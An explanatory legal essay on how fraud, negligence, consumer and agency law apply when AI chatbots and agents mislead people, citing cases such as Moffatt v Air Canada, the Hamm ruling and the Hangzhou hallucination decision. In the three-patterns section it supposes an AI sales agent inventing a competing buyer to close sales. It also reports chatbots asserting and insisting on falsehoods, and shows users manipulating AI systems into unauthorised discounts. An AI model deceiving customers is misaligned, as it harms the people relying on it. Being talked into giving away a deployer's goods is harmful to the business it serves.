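# How far existing fraud and agency law covers deception by AI

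## What has to be proved when someone has been deceived, and where does AI come in?

The law on deception consists of civil, regulatory and criminal rules for cases in which one person misleads another, usually over money. Judges and legislators made most of these rules with human liars and careless human advisers in mind. Software built on artificial intelligence (AI) now answers customers, imitates voices, negotiates and makes purchases, and some of its statements are false. Courts and regulators in England, the United States, Canada, China and the European Union must work out how far the existing rules apply when a machine produced the misleading words. That depends on what a victim must prove. English law is a convenient starting point because its tests are old, short and widely copied.

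A used-car dealer tells a customer that a car has done 40,000 miles, knowing it has done 140,000. The customer believes this and pays £9,000 for a car worth £3,000. In England the dealer has committed the civil wrong of deceit, and the customer can sue for damages. If the mileage was a term of the sale, the dealer has also broken the contract. A regulator can treat the same statement as an unfair commercial practice and fine the business, and a prosecutor can charge the dealer with fraud.

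Each legal route has its own requirements for proof, so a case can fail on one and succeed on another. Lord Bramwell compared the civil claims in *Derry v Peek* (1889), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A person can sue over a broken warranty or over a lie that led them into a contract. A material misstatement made without fraud may entitle the other side to undo the contract, but it does not by itself support a claim for deceit.

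### Deceit

*Derry v Peek* is still the leading case on what counts as fraud in a civil claim. In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus telling investors that a special Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. The Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors took this consent for granted. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable ground for believing their statement was true. The House of Lords reversed that decision because they had honestly believed it.

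Lord Herschell gave the test that courts still use. A false statement is fraudulent if its maker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is reckless, meaning they do not care whether it is true. Carelessness in checking the facts, however bad, is not fraud. But a person who deliberately avoids finding out the truth has no honest belief, and the lack of any reasonable basis for a claimed belief may be good evidence that the person did not hold it. A speaker who wished the listener no harm can still commit fraud, because motive is irrelevant.

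The Court of Appeal, in *ECO3 v Ludsin* (2013), divided the wrong into four ingredients:

1. The defendant makes a false representation to the claimant.
2. The defendant knows that it is false, or is reckless about whether it is true.
3. The defendant intends the claimant to act on it.
4. The claimant does act on it, and loses by doing so.

In that case an investor put money into a development site, believing that the owner was selling it for £12.5 million. The owner was in fact selling it for £9.3 million to a company that two of the defendants controlled, and that company was reselling it at the higher price. The defendants argued on appeal that the trial judge had never found an "intention to deceive". The court answered that the phrase is only shorthand for ingredients 2 and 3, so a claimant need not prove a further wicked purpose. But both ingredients are states of mind, and a claimant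 must prove that somebody had them.

Lord Herschell had some reservations about his conclusion, because he thought that people who sell shares to the public ought to take care over what they tell buyers. He saw a case for making them liable for carelessness, but he did not want courts to stretch the word "fraud" to cover it. He left the change to Parliament, which legislated on company prospectuses the following year.

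### Negligent misrepresentation

For other careless statements, judges made the major change in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency was about to place orders for a client on terms that made the agency itself liable to pay. Through its own bank, it asked the client's bank whether the client was financially sound. The client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", but the client could not pay, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords rejected the agency's claim because of that disclaimer, but held that without it the client's bank would have owed the agency a duty of care, even though they had no contract.

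The UK Supreme Court, in *Steel v NRAM Limited* (2018), traced how later judges refined that duty and confirmed that it still rests on an "assumption of responsibility" by the speaker. A claimant must prove that:

1. The defendant, or someone speaking for the defendant, made a false statement.
2. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, having assumed responsibility for the statement. This normally requires that the claimant's reliance was reasonable and that the defendant should have foreseen it.
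3. The defendant did not take reasonable care.
4. The claimant relied on the statement and suffered foreseeable loss as a result.

*Steel* shows that the second element can decide a case. A borrower's solicitor emailed the lender that her client was paying off its whole loan, when it was repaying only part. The lender gave up its security over the remaining property and eventually lost almost £370,000. The solicitor had been grossly careless, but she won because the lender could have checked the email against its own file, so its reliance was not reasonable. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's prices is in a different position because they have no file to check.

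To prove deceit, the claimant must show that the defendant was dishonest or indifferent to whether the statement was true. No special relationship is needed, because the duty not to lie doesn't depend on the defendant having assumed responsibility to the claimant. Negligent misrepresentation requires no dishonesty, but the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take care. In English law, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes a claim easier when the false statement led the claimant into a contract with the defendant, because the defendant must then prove reasonable grounds for believing the statement.

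Whether a false statement counts as deceit or as carelessness can change the size of the award as well as the chance of getting one. In *Smith New Court Securities Ltd v Citibank N.A.* (1996), a buyer paid too much for shares because of a fraudulent misrepresentation, and the shares then fell much further when an unconnected fraud on the company came to light. The Court of Appeal had measured the loss against what the shares would have fetched on the day of the sale, 78p each, but the House of Lords allowed the buyer the full difference between what it had paid and what it finally recovered by selling. McGowan, a lawyer who has written on the case, summarises the principle: a fraudster pays for all the consequences of the fraud, foreseeable or not. In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), as reported by Estates Gazette, lenders had relied on careless valuers'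 inflated valuations and would not otherwise have lent, yet the Lords refused to make the valuers pay for the later fall in the property market. Under the 1967 Act, however, the Court of Appeal has applied the fraud measure even to honest defendants, a ruling that academics have attacked and the Lords have left open.

### Misleading conduct

Under consumer-protection statutes, by contrast, liability depends on the effect of a business's conduct and mostly not on what anyone intended. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has governed unfair trading in Great Britain since April 2025, a practice is unfair if it misleads and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. Even giving true information counts as a misleading action if the trader presents it misleadingly, as the official-backed guidance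 site Business Companion explains. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the ban on deceptive practices in the US Federal Trade Commission Act work similarly.

A regulator under such a statute does not have to prove a guilty mind, a duty of care, or that any particular customer relied on the statement. But these statutes have a narrower reach. The British rules protect consumers, so the investor in *ECO3* and the lender in *Steel* could not have used them.

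The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, has applied this thinking to AI. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. An AI agent is software that takes actions by itself, such as processing refunds. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Courts don't have to follow the CMA's reading of the Act, but it is consistent with how little fault matters under the Act.

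### Whose statement is it?

If a salesman, rather than the dealership's owner, gave the customer the false mileage, the customer can usually still sue the business, partly because of the law of agency. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal, in dealings with outsiders. If the principal has given the agent power to make a statement or a bargain, the agent has actual authority, and the agent's words count as the principal's own. They can also count as the principal's own if the principal only led the outsider to believe the agent had that power, which is called apparent authority. These rules are justified because a company can speak only through people, chooses and instructs those people, and profits from their sales, and because outsiders cannot see the company's private instructions to them.

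A business can also be vicariously liable for its staff, which means it must pay for a wrong an employee committed in the course of the job, even if the business itself did nothing wrong. Agency and vicarious liability both require a second person who spoke or acted.

An AI system is not a person in law. It cannot own money, owe a duty or be a defendant, and calling it an "agent" does not make it a legal agent. The fullest English treatment of the consequences is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice. In it, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how they expect courts to apply existing law to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI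 goes wrong?* that the statement does not cover how AI systems form contracts. The statement is not binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive.

Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong committed by an employee. The taskforce reasons that software cannot commit a wrong, so a business cannot be vicariously liable for it. The business may still be liable for an employee who misuses AI, or for its own carelessness in choosing and supervising the system. A few duties are also "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the statement, an NHS trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

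This is compatible with the CMA's advice that a firm answers for an AI agent as it does for an employee, because the CMA is describing a firm's duties under consumer statutes and the taskforce is describing private claims for damages. The regulator may therefore have an easy case against a firm that a victim would struggle to sue in negligence.

### Three patterns

The used-car sale can go wrong through AI in three ways, each of which puts pressure on a different part of these tests.

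In the most familiar case, *a person uses AI to deceive*. The dealer clones the voice of the customer's regular mechanic and has it vouch for the car. This meets the requirements of deceit, since the dealer knows the truth and wants the customer to act on the lie. It doesn't help the dealer that a machine produced the words, because someone who knowingly adopts another's untrue statement can be liable in deceit. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Harris Society Lecture* (2025) includes the related case of a defendant who gives false information to an innocent go-between, intending it to reach the victim. If the dealer has disappeared with the money, the victim may turn to somebody who told no lie, such as the bank that carried out a payment the victim had authorised, or the company that built the cloning tool. Duty of care and causation are then difficult to prove, because the immediate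 cause of the loss was a stranger's crime.

In the second pattern, *a firm's AI makes a false statement by mistake*. The dealership's website chatbot picks up the wrong record and gives the mileage as 40,000, and nobody at the dealership knows until the customer complains. Deceit fits poorly unless the managers did not care whether the chatbot told the truth. Negligent misrepresentation is a more natural claim, but it can be hard to prove that the statement counts as the dealership's. It can also be hard to prove a lack of care, because a chatbot cannot be careless. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in human decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the false answer itself.

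The hardest cases are when *an AI agent misleads without being told to*. The dealership tells an AI agent to clear old stock and lets it negotiate by message. The agent tells buyers that another customer is arriving that afternoon with a deposit. No such customer exists, but such messages close sales. No one at the dealership wrote the message, asked for it or saw it. Unlike the chatbot's wrong mileage, this falsehood serves the goal the firm set. Even so, it may be impossible to tell from a single message whether a falsehood is an error or a tactic.

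The mental element is hardest to apply here. In a passage that Freshfields quotes in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce accepts that a chatbot's statements could give rise to deceit, but only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that a human need not have reviewed each message, so long as people were sufficiently involved in deciding what the system would communicate and why. No English court has ruled on how much involvement is enough.

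In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), which the court discussed in *ECO3*, an estate agent told the buyers of a bungalow something false that he believed was true. The owner knew the facts that made it false but did not know that the agent was saying it. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. When the speaker is an AI agent, a claimant in deceit has to look for the whole of the guilty mind among the people who built the system, set its goal or left it running.

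## Is a business liable when its chatbot tells a customer something false?

The best-known claim for negligent misrepresentation over a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it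 did not accept such requests after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in all and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt then brought a claim without a lawyer and never mentioned negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided that this was what the complaint amounted to, and found for Moffatt on each element:

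1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
2. The chatbot's answer was misleading.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt relied on the answer, and it was reasonable to do so, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, since they would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

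The third finding has the least support. Rivers had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and he did not identify anything the airline should have done differently. He based the finding on the chatbot's wrong answer and the airline's poor explanation. Air Canada argued that the right information was on the linked page, but Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.

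Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". In Rivers's paraphrase, the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

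That reasoning avoids agency law. In an email discussion among lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hoyle (2024) would reach the same result through apparent authority, by treating the chatbot like a member of staff on a live chat. Treating the chatbot as part of the business's website seems safer, because it does not require anyone to pretend that software is a person.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the same flights would have cost at a bereavement fare of C$380 each way, plus taxes and charges. Two arithmetic errors made the award C$20 too small. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put claimants where they would have been if nobody had misled them, and Moffatt would then not have bought these tickets. The award instead gave Moffatt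 roughly the price the chatbot had described, much as if the airline had promised it.

### How much the case decides

Rivers's decision binds no court. The law firm Lenczner Slaght, in *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the case on paper, without a hearing, and an employee represented the airline. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National, predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

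Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used generative AI, which composes new text instead of selecting from prepared answers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the system, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT came out. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling may not go even that far, because Air Canada's chatbot may itself have been pre-programmed. If it was, a person wrote the wrong answer and could have checked it, which makes carelessness much easier to find.

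The airline might also have had a defence in contract. It relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. Another company could file its terms, but that might not be enough under English law, which Hoyle thinks would offer at least two ways to attack a term that excluded liability.

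### The firm's words and the firm's carelessness

No English court has decided a similar case. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, argues from two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions that a firm that markets a chatbot as an intelligent assistant would owe its customers a duty of care, but accepts that the question is open. The most detailed guidance is the UKJT's legal statement of July 2026.

Six barristers drafted the statement: Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. LawtechUK, the body that set up the taskforce, also lists the academics and practitioners they consulted. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, as Fountain Court notes in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets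 and digital securities, according to Whittaker.

The taskforce first asks whether the false statement is the firm's. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce's view is that no English authority decides whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a person. The taskforce expects a firm to be responsible if it holds the chatbot out as speaking for it, or represents that what the chatbot says is correct. The representation can be implicit. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may imply that it has authorised everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. This reasoning is close to Rivers's.

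By contrast, someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its contents, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A letting agent who forwards a general-purpose chatbot's summary of tenancy law, labelled as such, might be in this position. An airline could not plausibly claim the same ignorance of its own refund policy. This distinction may help explain why a court in Hangzhou, China, refused to hold a company to a promise of compensation made by its general-purpose chatbot.

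If the statement is the firm's, the customer must still prove carelessness, and the taskforce is more cautious than Rivers on this point. It defines AI as autonomous technology, whose output its user cannot fully predict or control, so it focuses on human decisions about design, testing and deployment. In a case like Moffatt's, the court would ask whether the airline had given the chatbot its current fare rules, tested it on obvious questions and acted on complaints. If the airline had done all of this and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer, the claim could fail.

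The customer will rarely know what the business did. Enyo Law lists the relevant evidence as audit logs, testing records and model documentation, and expects experts to play a central role. The business or its supplier holds most of those records, and a customer with a C$650 claim is unlikely to hire an expert.

A customer who bought something from the firm because of the false answer could instead sue under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which puts the burden on the firm to prove that it reasonably believed the answer was true. It is not obvious how a firm could prove this if nobody there had seen the answer. Read literally, the Act might make the firm liable however careful it had been, though a court could decide that reasonable confidence in the system was enough.

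### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled in May 2026 on a chatbot that certainly used AI. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick", and neither had completed specialist training. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were, and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

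A consumer association sued Aesthetify under the German law on unfair competition. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. It added that an outside contractor had built the system and trained it only on Aesthetify's website texts, which contained no such error.

The court held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. It relied on an earlier decision by the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. In that case too, no human had looked at each document, but a company had chosen to use the software. The judges also noted that, after the complaint, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The company could hardly claim to have no control over the system when it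 had corrected it so easily.

Since the chatbot was not a third party, the court did not need to decide whether Aesthetify had supervised it carefully. But it added that the company would have lost on that question too. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a careful business would have foreseen the question and the risk of an invented answer, and guarded against it before launch. The passage shows how a court could find carelessness in testing and deployment without knowing how the model produced a particular sentence.

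The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It also gave permission to appeal, and the judgment was not yet final when Eckert (2026) wrote about it in *Liability for AI* in June.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), reads the Canadian and German decisions as signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for chatbots on their own websites. This description fits *Hamm* better than *Moffatt*, because the German association sought an injunction and, unlike Moffatt, did not have to show that anyone had relied on the answers or lost money. In November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position as Britain's CMA. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses*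 (2026), the Commission told firms that they can be responsible if a chatbot promises a refund policy they do not offer, even if they bought the tool from someone else.

### Do warnings protect the firm?

A disclaimer protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne*, and a firm might hope that a notice beside the chat window would protect it too. In *New tech, old law part 2* (2026), Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to tell users that the chatbot runs on AI, that its answers may be wrong and that its views are not the organisation's. Such a notice could make it harder for a customer to argue that the firm assumed responsibility for the answer, or that relying on it was reasonable.

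But the bank was giving a free reference about somebody else's finances to a business it had no contract with, whereas an airline that answers a question about its own fares is trying to sell a ticket. The firm installed the chatbot so that customers would use it instead of telephoning, so it is hard for it to argue that they should not believe the answers. The Hamm judges made this point when Aesthetify argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. They found no evidence that everyone knows this, and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that Aesthetify would not have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted chatbots.

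Google made a similar argument to a regional court in Munich later that month. Its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content and not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). Google's warning reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", according to *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026). DW reports that the judges were not persuaded that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign of being unreliable. Google plans to appeal (Boyd, 2026).

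Neither case fully tests a disclaimer against a misled customer. Aesthetify relied on what the public supposedly knows, not on a notice it had displayed. The publishers in Munich complained of damage to their reputations, and a warning to readers could not waive the publishers' rights. A court might take a different view of a prominent notice, next to the answer, telling the customer to confirm the refund rules on a named page before paying. In England, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, even that notice would bind a consumer only if it were fair. A general disclaimer at the foot of the screen seems unlikely to protect the business much.

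*Moffatt* sets a low standard for how much a customer must check. Moffatt asked a plain question, kept a screenshot and acted on the answer, and did not have to compare it with the rest of the website. The Hamm court left open whether a firm would also be liable for falsehoods that a user provoked with slanted questions. A customer who already knows the right answer, or could find it in their own records as the lender in *Steel* could, has a weak claim. Courts may also expect more checking from a business than from a private individual. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the taskforce treats the type of user and the amount of checking as relevant to contributory negligence, a defence that reduces damages when the claimant was partly to blame.

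### Laws against blaming the machine

DLA Piper had found no American decision like *Moffatt* by June 2026, but legislators in two states have already addressed the argument that the AI was responsible. Utah's rule came first, taking effect on 1 May 2024. The Utah Legislature repealed that version a year later and re-enacted the rule in *S.B. 226* (2025). It is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the legislature amended in 2026. Under that section, a business accused of breaking a consumer law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or was used to further the violation.

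The rule covers only those consumer statutes and leaves other legal remedies unchanged, so it doesn't directly help a customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation. The state must also still prove every element of the underlying statute, including that somebody knew, if the statute requires a knowing violation.

Utah also requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with AI if the consumer clearly asks. A business whose chatbot discloses this at the start and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement action for breaking the disclosure rules. This protection does not cover false statements by the chatbot, so disclosure is not a defense to a charge of misleading customers.

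California's rule is broader because it applies to civil claims generally. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault.

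*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Krell, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature identified the legal concern as intervening causation, the rule that an independent event can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A company might argue that its AI's unpredictable decision was such an event.

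The statute rules out that argument when it is made directly, but a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, which often amounts to the same thing. English law appears to reach the same result without a statute. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce expects a developer or deployer to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Unforeseeability is a weak defence for customer-service chatbots, because any business that installs one now knows that it may invent an answer.

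For false statements to customers, both laws mostly restate what courts were already likely to decide. The defence that California's new section removes is much like the one Rivers rejected in a single paragraph. In practice, the laws save claimants the time and money needed to defeat the argument, which may matter more in a large injury case with well-funded defendants. A Californian passenger with Moffatt's complaint would still have to prove every element of the claim.

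## Can a chatbot's promise bind the company behind it?

Moffatt won compensation for a false statement about a refund policy that already existed. A chatbot can also make a promise, such as an offer of 80% off an order. A promise is about what the company will do in future, so a customer who wants to enforce it normally has to show that it became part of a contract. In English and American law, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, something given in return (consideration) and an intention to be legally bound. Judges assess that intention objectively, by what a reasonable customer would have understood from the company's words and conduct. Contract law is therefore easier to apply to software than the law of deceit, because the claimant does not have to identify a person who had a particular state of mind.

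Claims for breach of contract and misrepresentation also lead to different awards. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers £8,000 worth of goods for £1,600, and the shop then refuses to supply them. If there was a contract, the customer can recover what the promise was worth, which is £6,400 if the same goods cost £8,000 elsewhere. For misrepresentation, the customer recovers only what they lost by being misled, which may be nothing if the shop has returned their money.

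### Apparent authority

If a human sales assistant had offered the discount, a court would ask whether the assistant had authority to do so. An assistant whose manager has set a limit of 10% has no actual authority to give 80%, but the shop may still be bound through apparent authority. American courts usually take the test from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It has no binding force, but judges often follow it. Section 2.03, which Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, can be broken into four steps:

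1. The principal made a "manifestation", meaning that it said or did something that outsiders could observe, such as putting the assistant behind a counter.
2. The customer believed that the assistant had authority to make this kind of bargain.
3. That belief was reasonable.
4. The belief is traceable to what the principal said or did.

The fourth step prevents agents from creating their own authority. If the assistant says "I'm allowed to do this", the shop is not bound by that statement alone, because it did not come from the shop.

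Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a customer-service chatbot fits this test because the business gives it a branded window and an official role, and customers have no reason to check its answers. Hinojosa also relies on the chatbot's assurances in conversation, but these are weaker evidence than the branding, which is the company's doing. A message in which the chatbot describes its own powers is like the assistant's "I'm allowed to do this".

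### Software as an instrument

The same *Restatement* is an obstacle to Hinojosa's argument because it allows only a person to be a principal or an agent. Its commentary describes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, likewise excludes machines and programs, even those that act as intermediaries. Section 2.03 of the *Restatement* does cover "an agent or other actor", so a person whom nobody appointed as an agent can have apparent authority. But it would be a stretch to read "other actor" as including a program that the commentary classes as a tool.

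The exclusion has a practical basis. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, and may have to pay if they exceed their authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that software cannot consent to anything and does not fear a lawsuit, so the rules that discipline human agents do not constrain it.

A court could apply apparent authority by analogy, asking what the customer could reasonably have believed if a human assistant had sent the same messages. The justification would be the purpose of agency law, which Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains as ensuring that people who choose to act through others bear the consequences of that choice. A company that replaces its assistants with a chatbot has made a similar choice, and it would be odd if the replacement freed it from bargains its staff could have made.

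Alternatively, a court could treat the chatbot's output as the company's own act. English judges did something like this for a simple machine in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), where a driver made a contract with a car park by driving up to its automatic barrier and taking a ticket. They did not ask whether the machine had authority. An American appeal court recently took a similar view of AI agents in a different field. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports the court's holding that when an AI agent enters a password-protected website, the person who directed it there is responsible and its developer is not.

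The second approach is simpler, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* reasoned in much the same way. But the car park's owner had chosen every word on the ticket, while a company does not choose the sentences its generative chatbot produces. If everything a chatbot produces is the company's act, some other rule must stop absurd outputs from becoming binding contracts.

### Statutes on automated contracts

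Legislators dealt with a basic version of the problem before generative AI existed. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human, or with another electronic agent even if no human knew what the two were doing. Despite the name, the Act does not make the program a legal agent. The drafters' commentary describes it as a tool and the person who uses it as responsible for the results.

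Under section 14, a company cannot escape a contract merely because no employee saw it. But other law determines the contract's terms, and section 14 does not make every chatbot message an offer. The Act sometimes lets a person who makes an error when dealing with a company's program cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error, but a company whose own program makes an error usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

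The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template that countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

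Both conditions must be met, which could cause trouble for a careless business. If a customer talks a chatbot into an absurd discount, the customer probably should know that the owner did not expect it. It is less clear whether the owner could reasonably have failed to expect it. Desai and Riedl mention a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop and people persuaded it to sell items at a loss. A retailer that gives a similar system the power to create discount codes therefore has some reason to expect such discounts.

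### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided whether a company had to honour a promise that its chatbot had made up. The fullest account is Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, in the *People's Court Daily*. On 29 June 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about a campus of the university that by most accounts did not exist, and when Liang objected, it insisted that the campus was real. It then promised to pay Liang 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) calls this offer a wager.

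The chatbot admitted its error only after Liang showed it the university's admissions information, and it suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan (about US$1,400). He argued that the false information had misled him and that the company had promised to pay. The court dismissed the whole claim, and neither side appealed.

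Under Chinese law, a promise takes effect as a "declaration of intent", a person's expression of a wish to create a legal obligation. The court held that the chatbot could not make such a declaration itself, because AI is not a legal person. It also held that the promise was not the company's declaration, for four reasons. The chatbot could not be the company's agent, representative or messenger, again because it was not a legal person. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own. Neither ordinary social attitudes nor trade customs gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. And there was no evidence that the company had ever told outsiders it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

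If the first reason had been enough, no chatbot's promise could ever bind a company in China. The other three depend on the facts, and would apply differently to a shop that programmed its chatbot to offer a particular discount. The second resembles the argument that a machine's output can be the company's own act. The last two are close to the test for apparent authority, since they concern what the company showed to outsiders and what Liang could reasonably believe.

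The judges treated the false information about the campus as a separate claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Liang wanted the company to be liable without proof of fault, as the manufacturer of a defective product can be. The court refused, because it regarded generative AI as a service. It reasoned that such a service has no single purpose against which anyone could inspect its quality, that false information is not usually highly dangerous, that the provider cannot foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. Liang therefore had to prove three things, and failed on each:

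- **Fault.** A provider must screen strictly for illegal content, but for ordinary errors it need only warn users clearly and use the industry's normal methods of improving accuracy. This company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers.
- **Loss.** Liang said that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the claim, but he produced no evidence of this.
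- **Causation.** The false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply, so even a proven loss would not have been its result.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the court had published only a summary and that the ruling does not settle what happens when a false answer causes serious harm. The article also reports that the court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

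The result is the opposite of *Moffatt*, but the two cases are easy to reconcile. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, and a passenger could assume that the airline knew its own rules. Liang was using a general-purpose tool, and the company that ran it had no connection with the university and no reason to stake money on how many campuses it had. Moffatt had also paid for flights, while Liang could not show that he had lost anything. The decisions do conflict on carelessness, which the Canadian tribunal inferred mainly from the wrong answer and the Hangzhou court did not.

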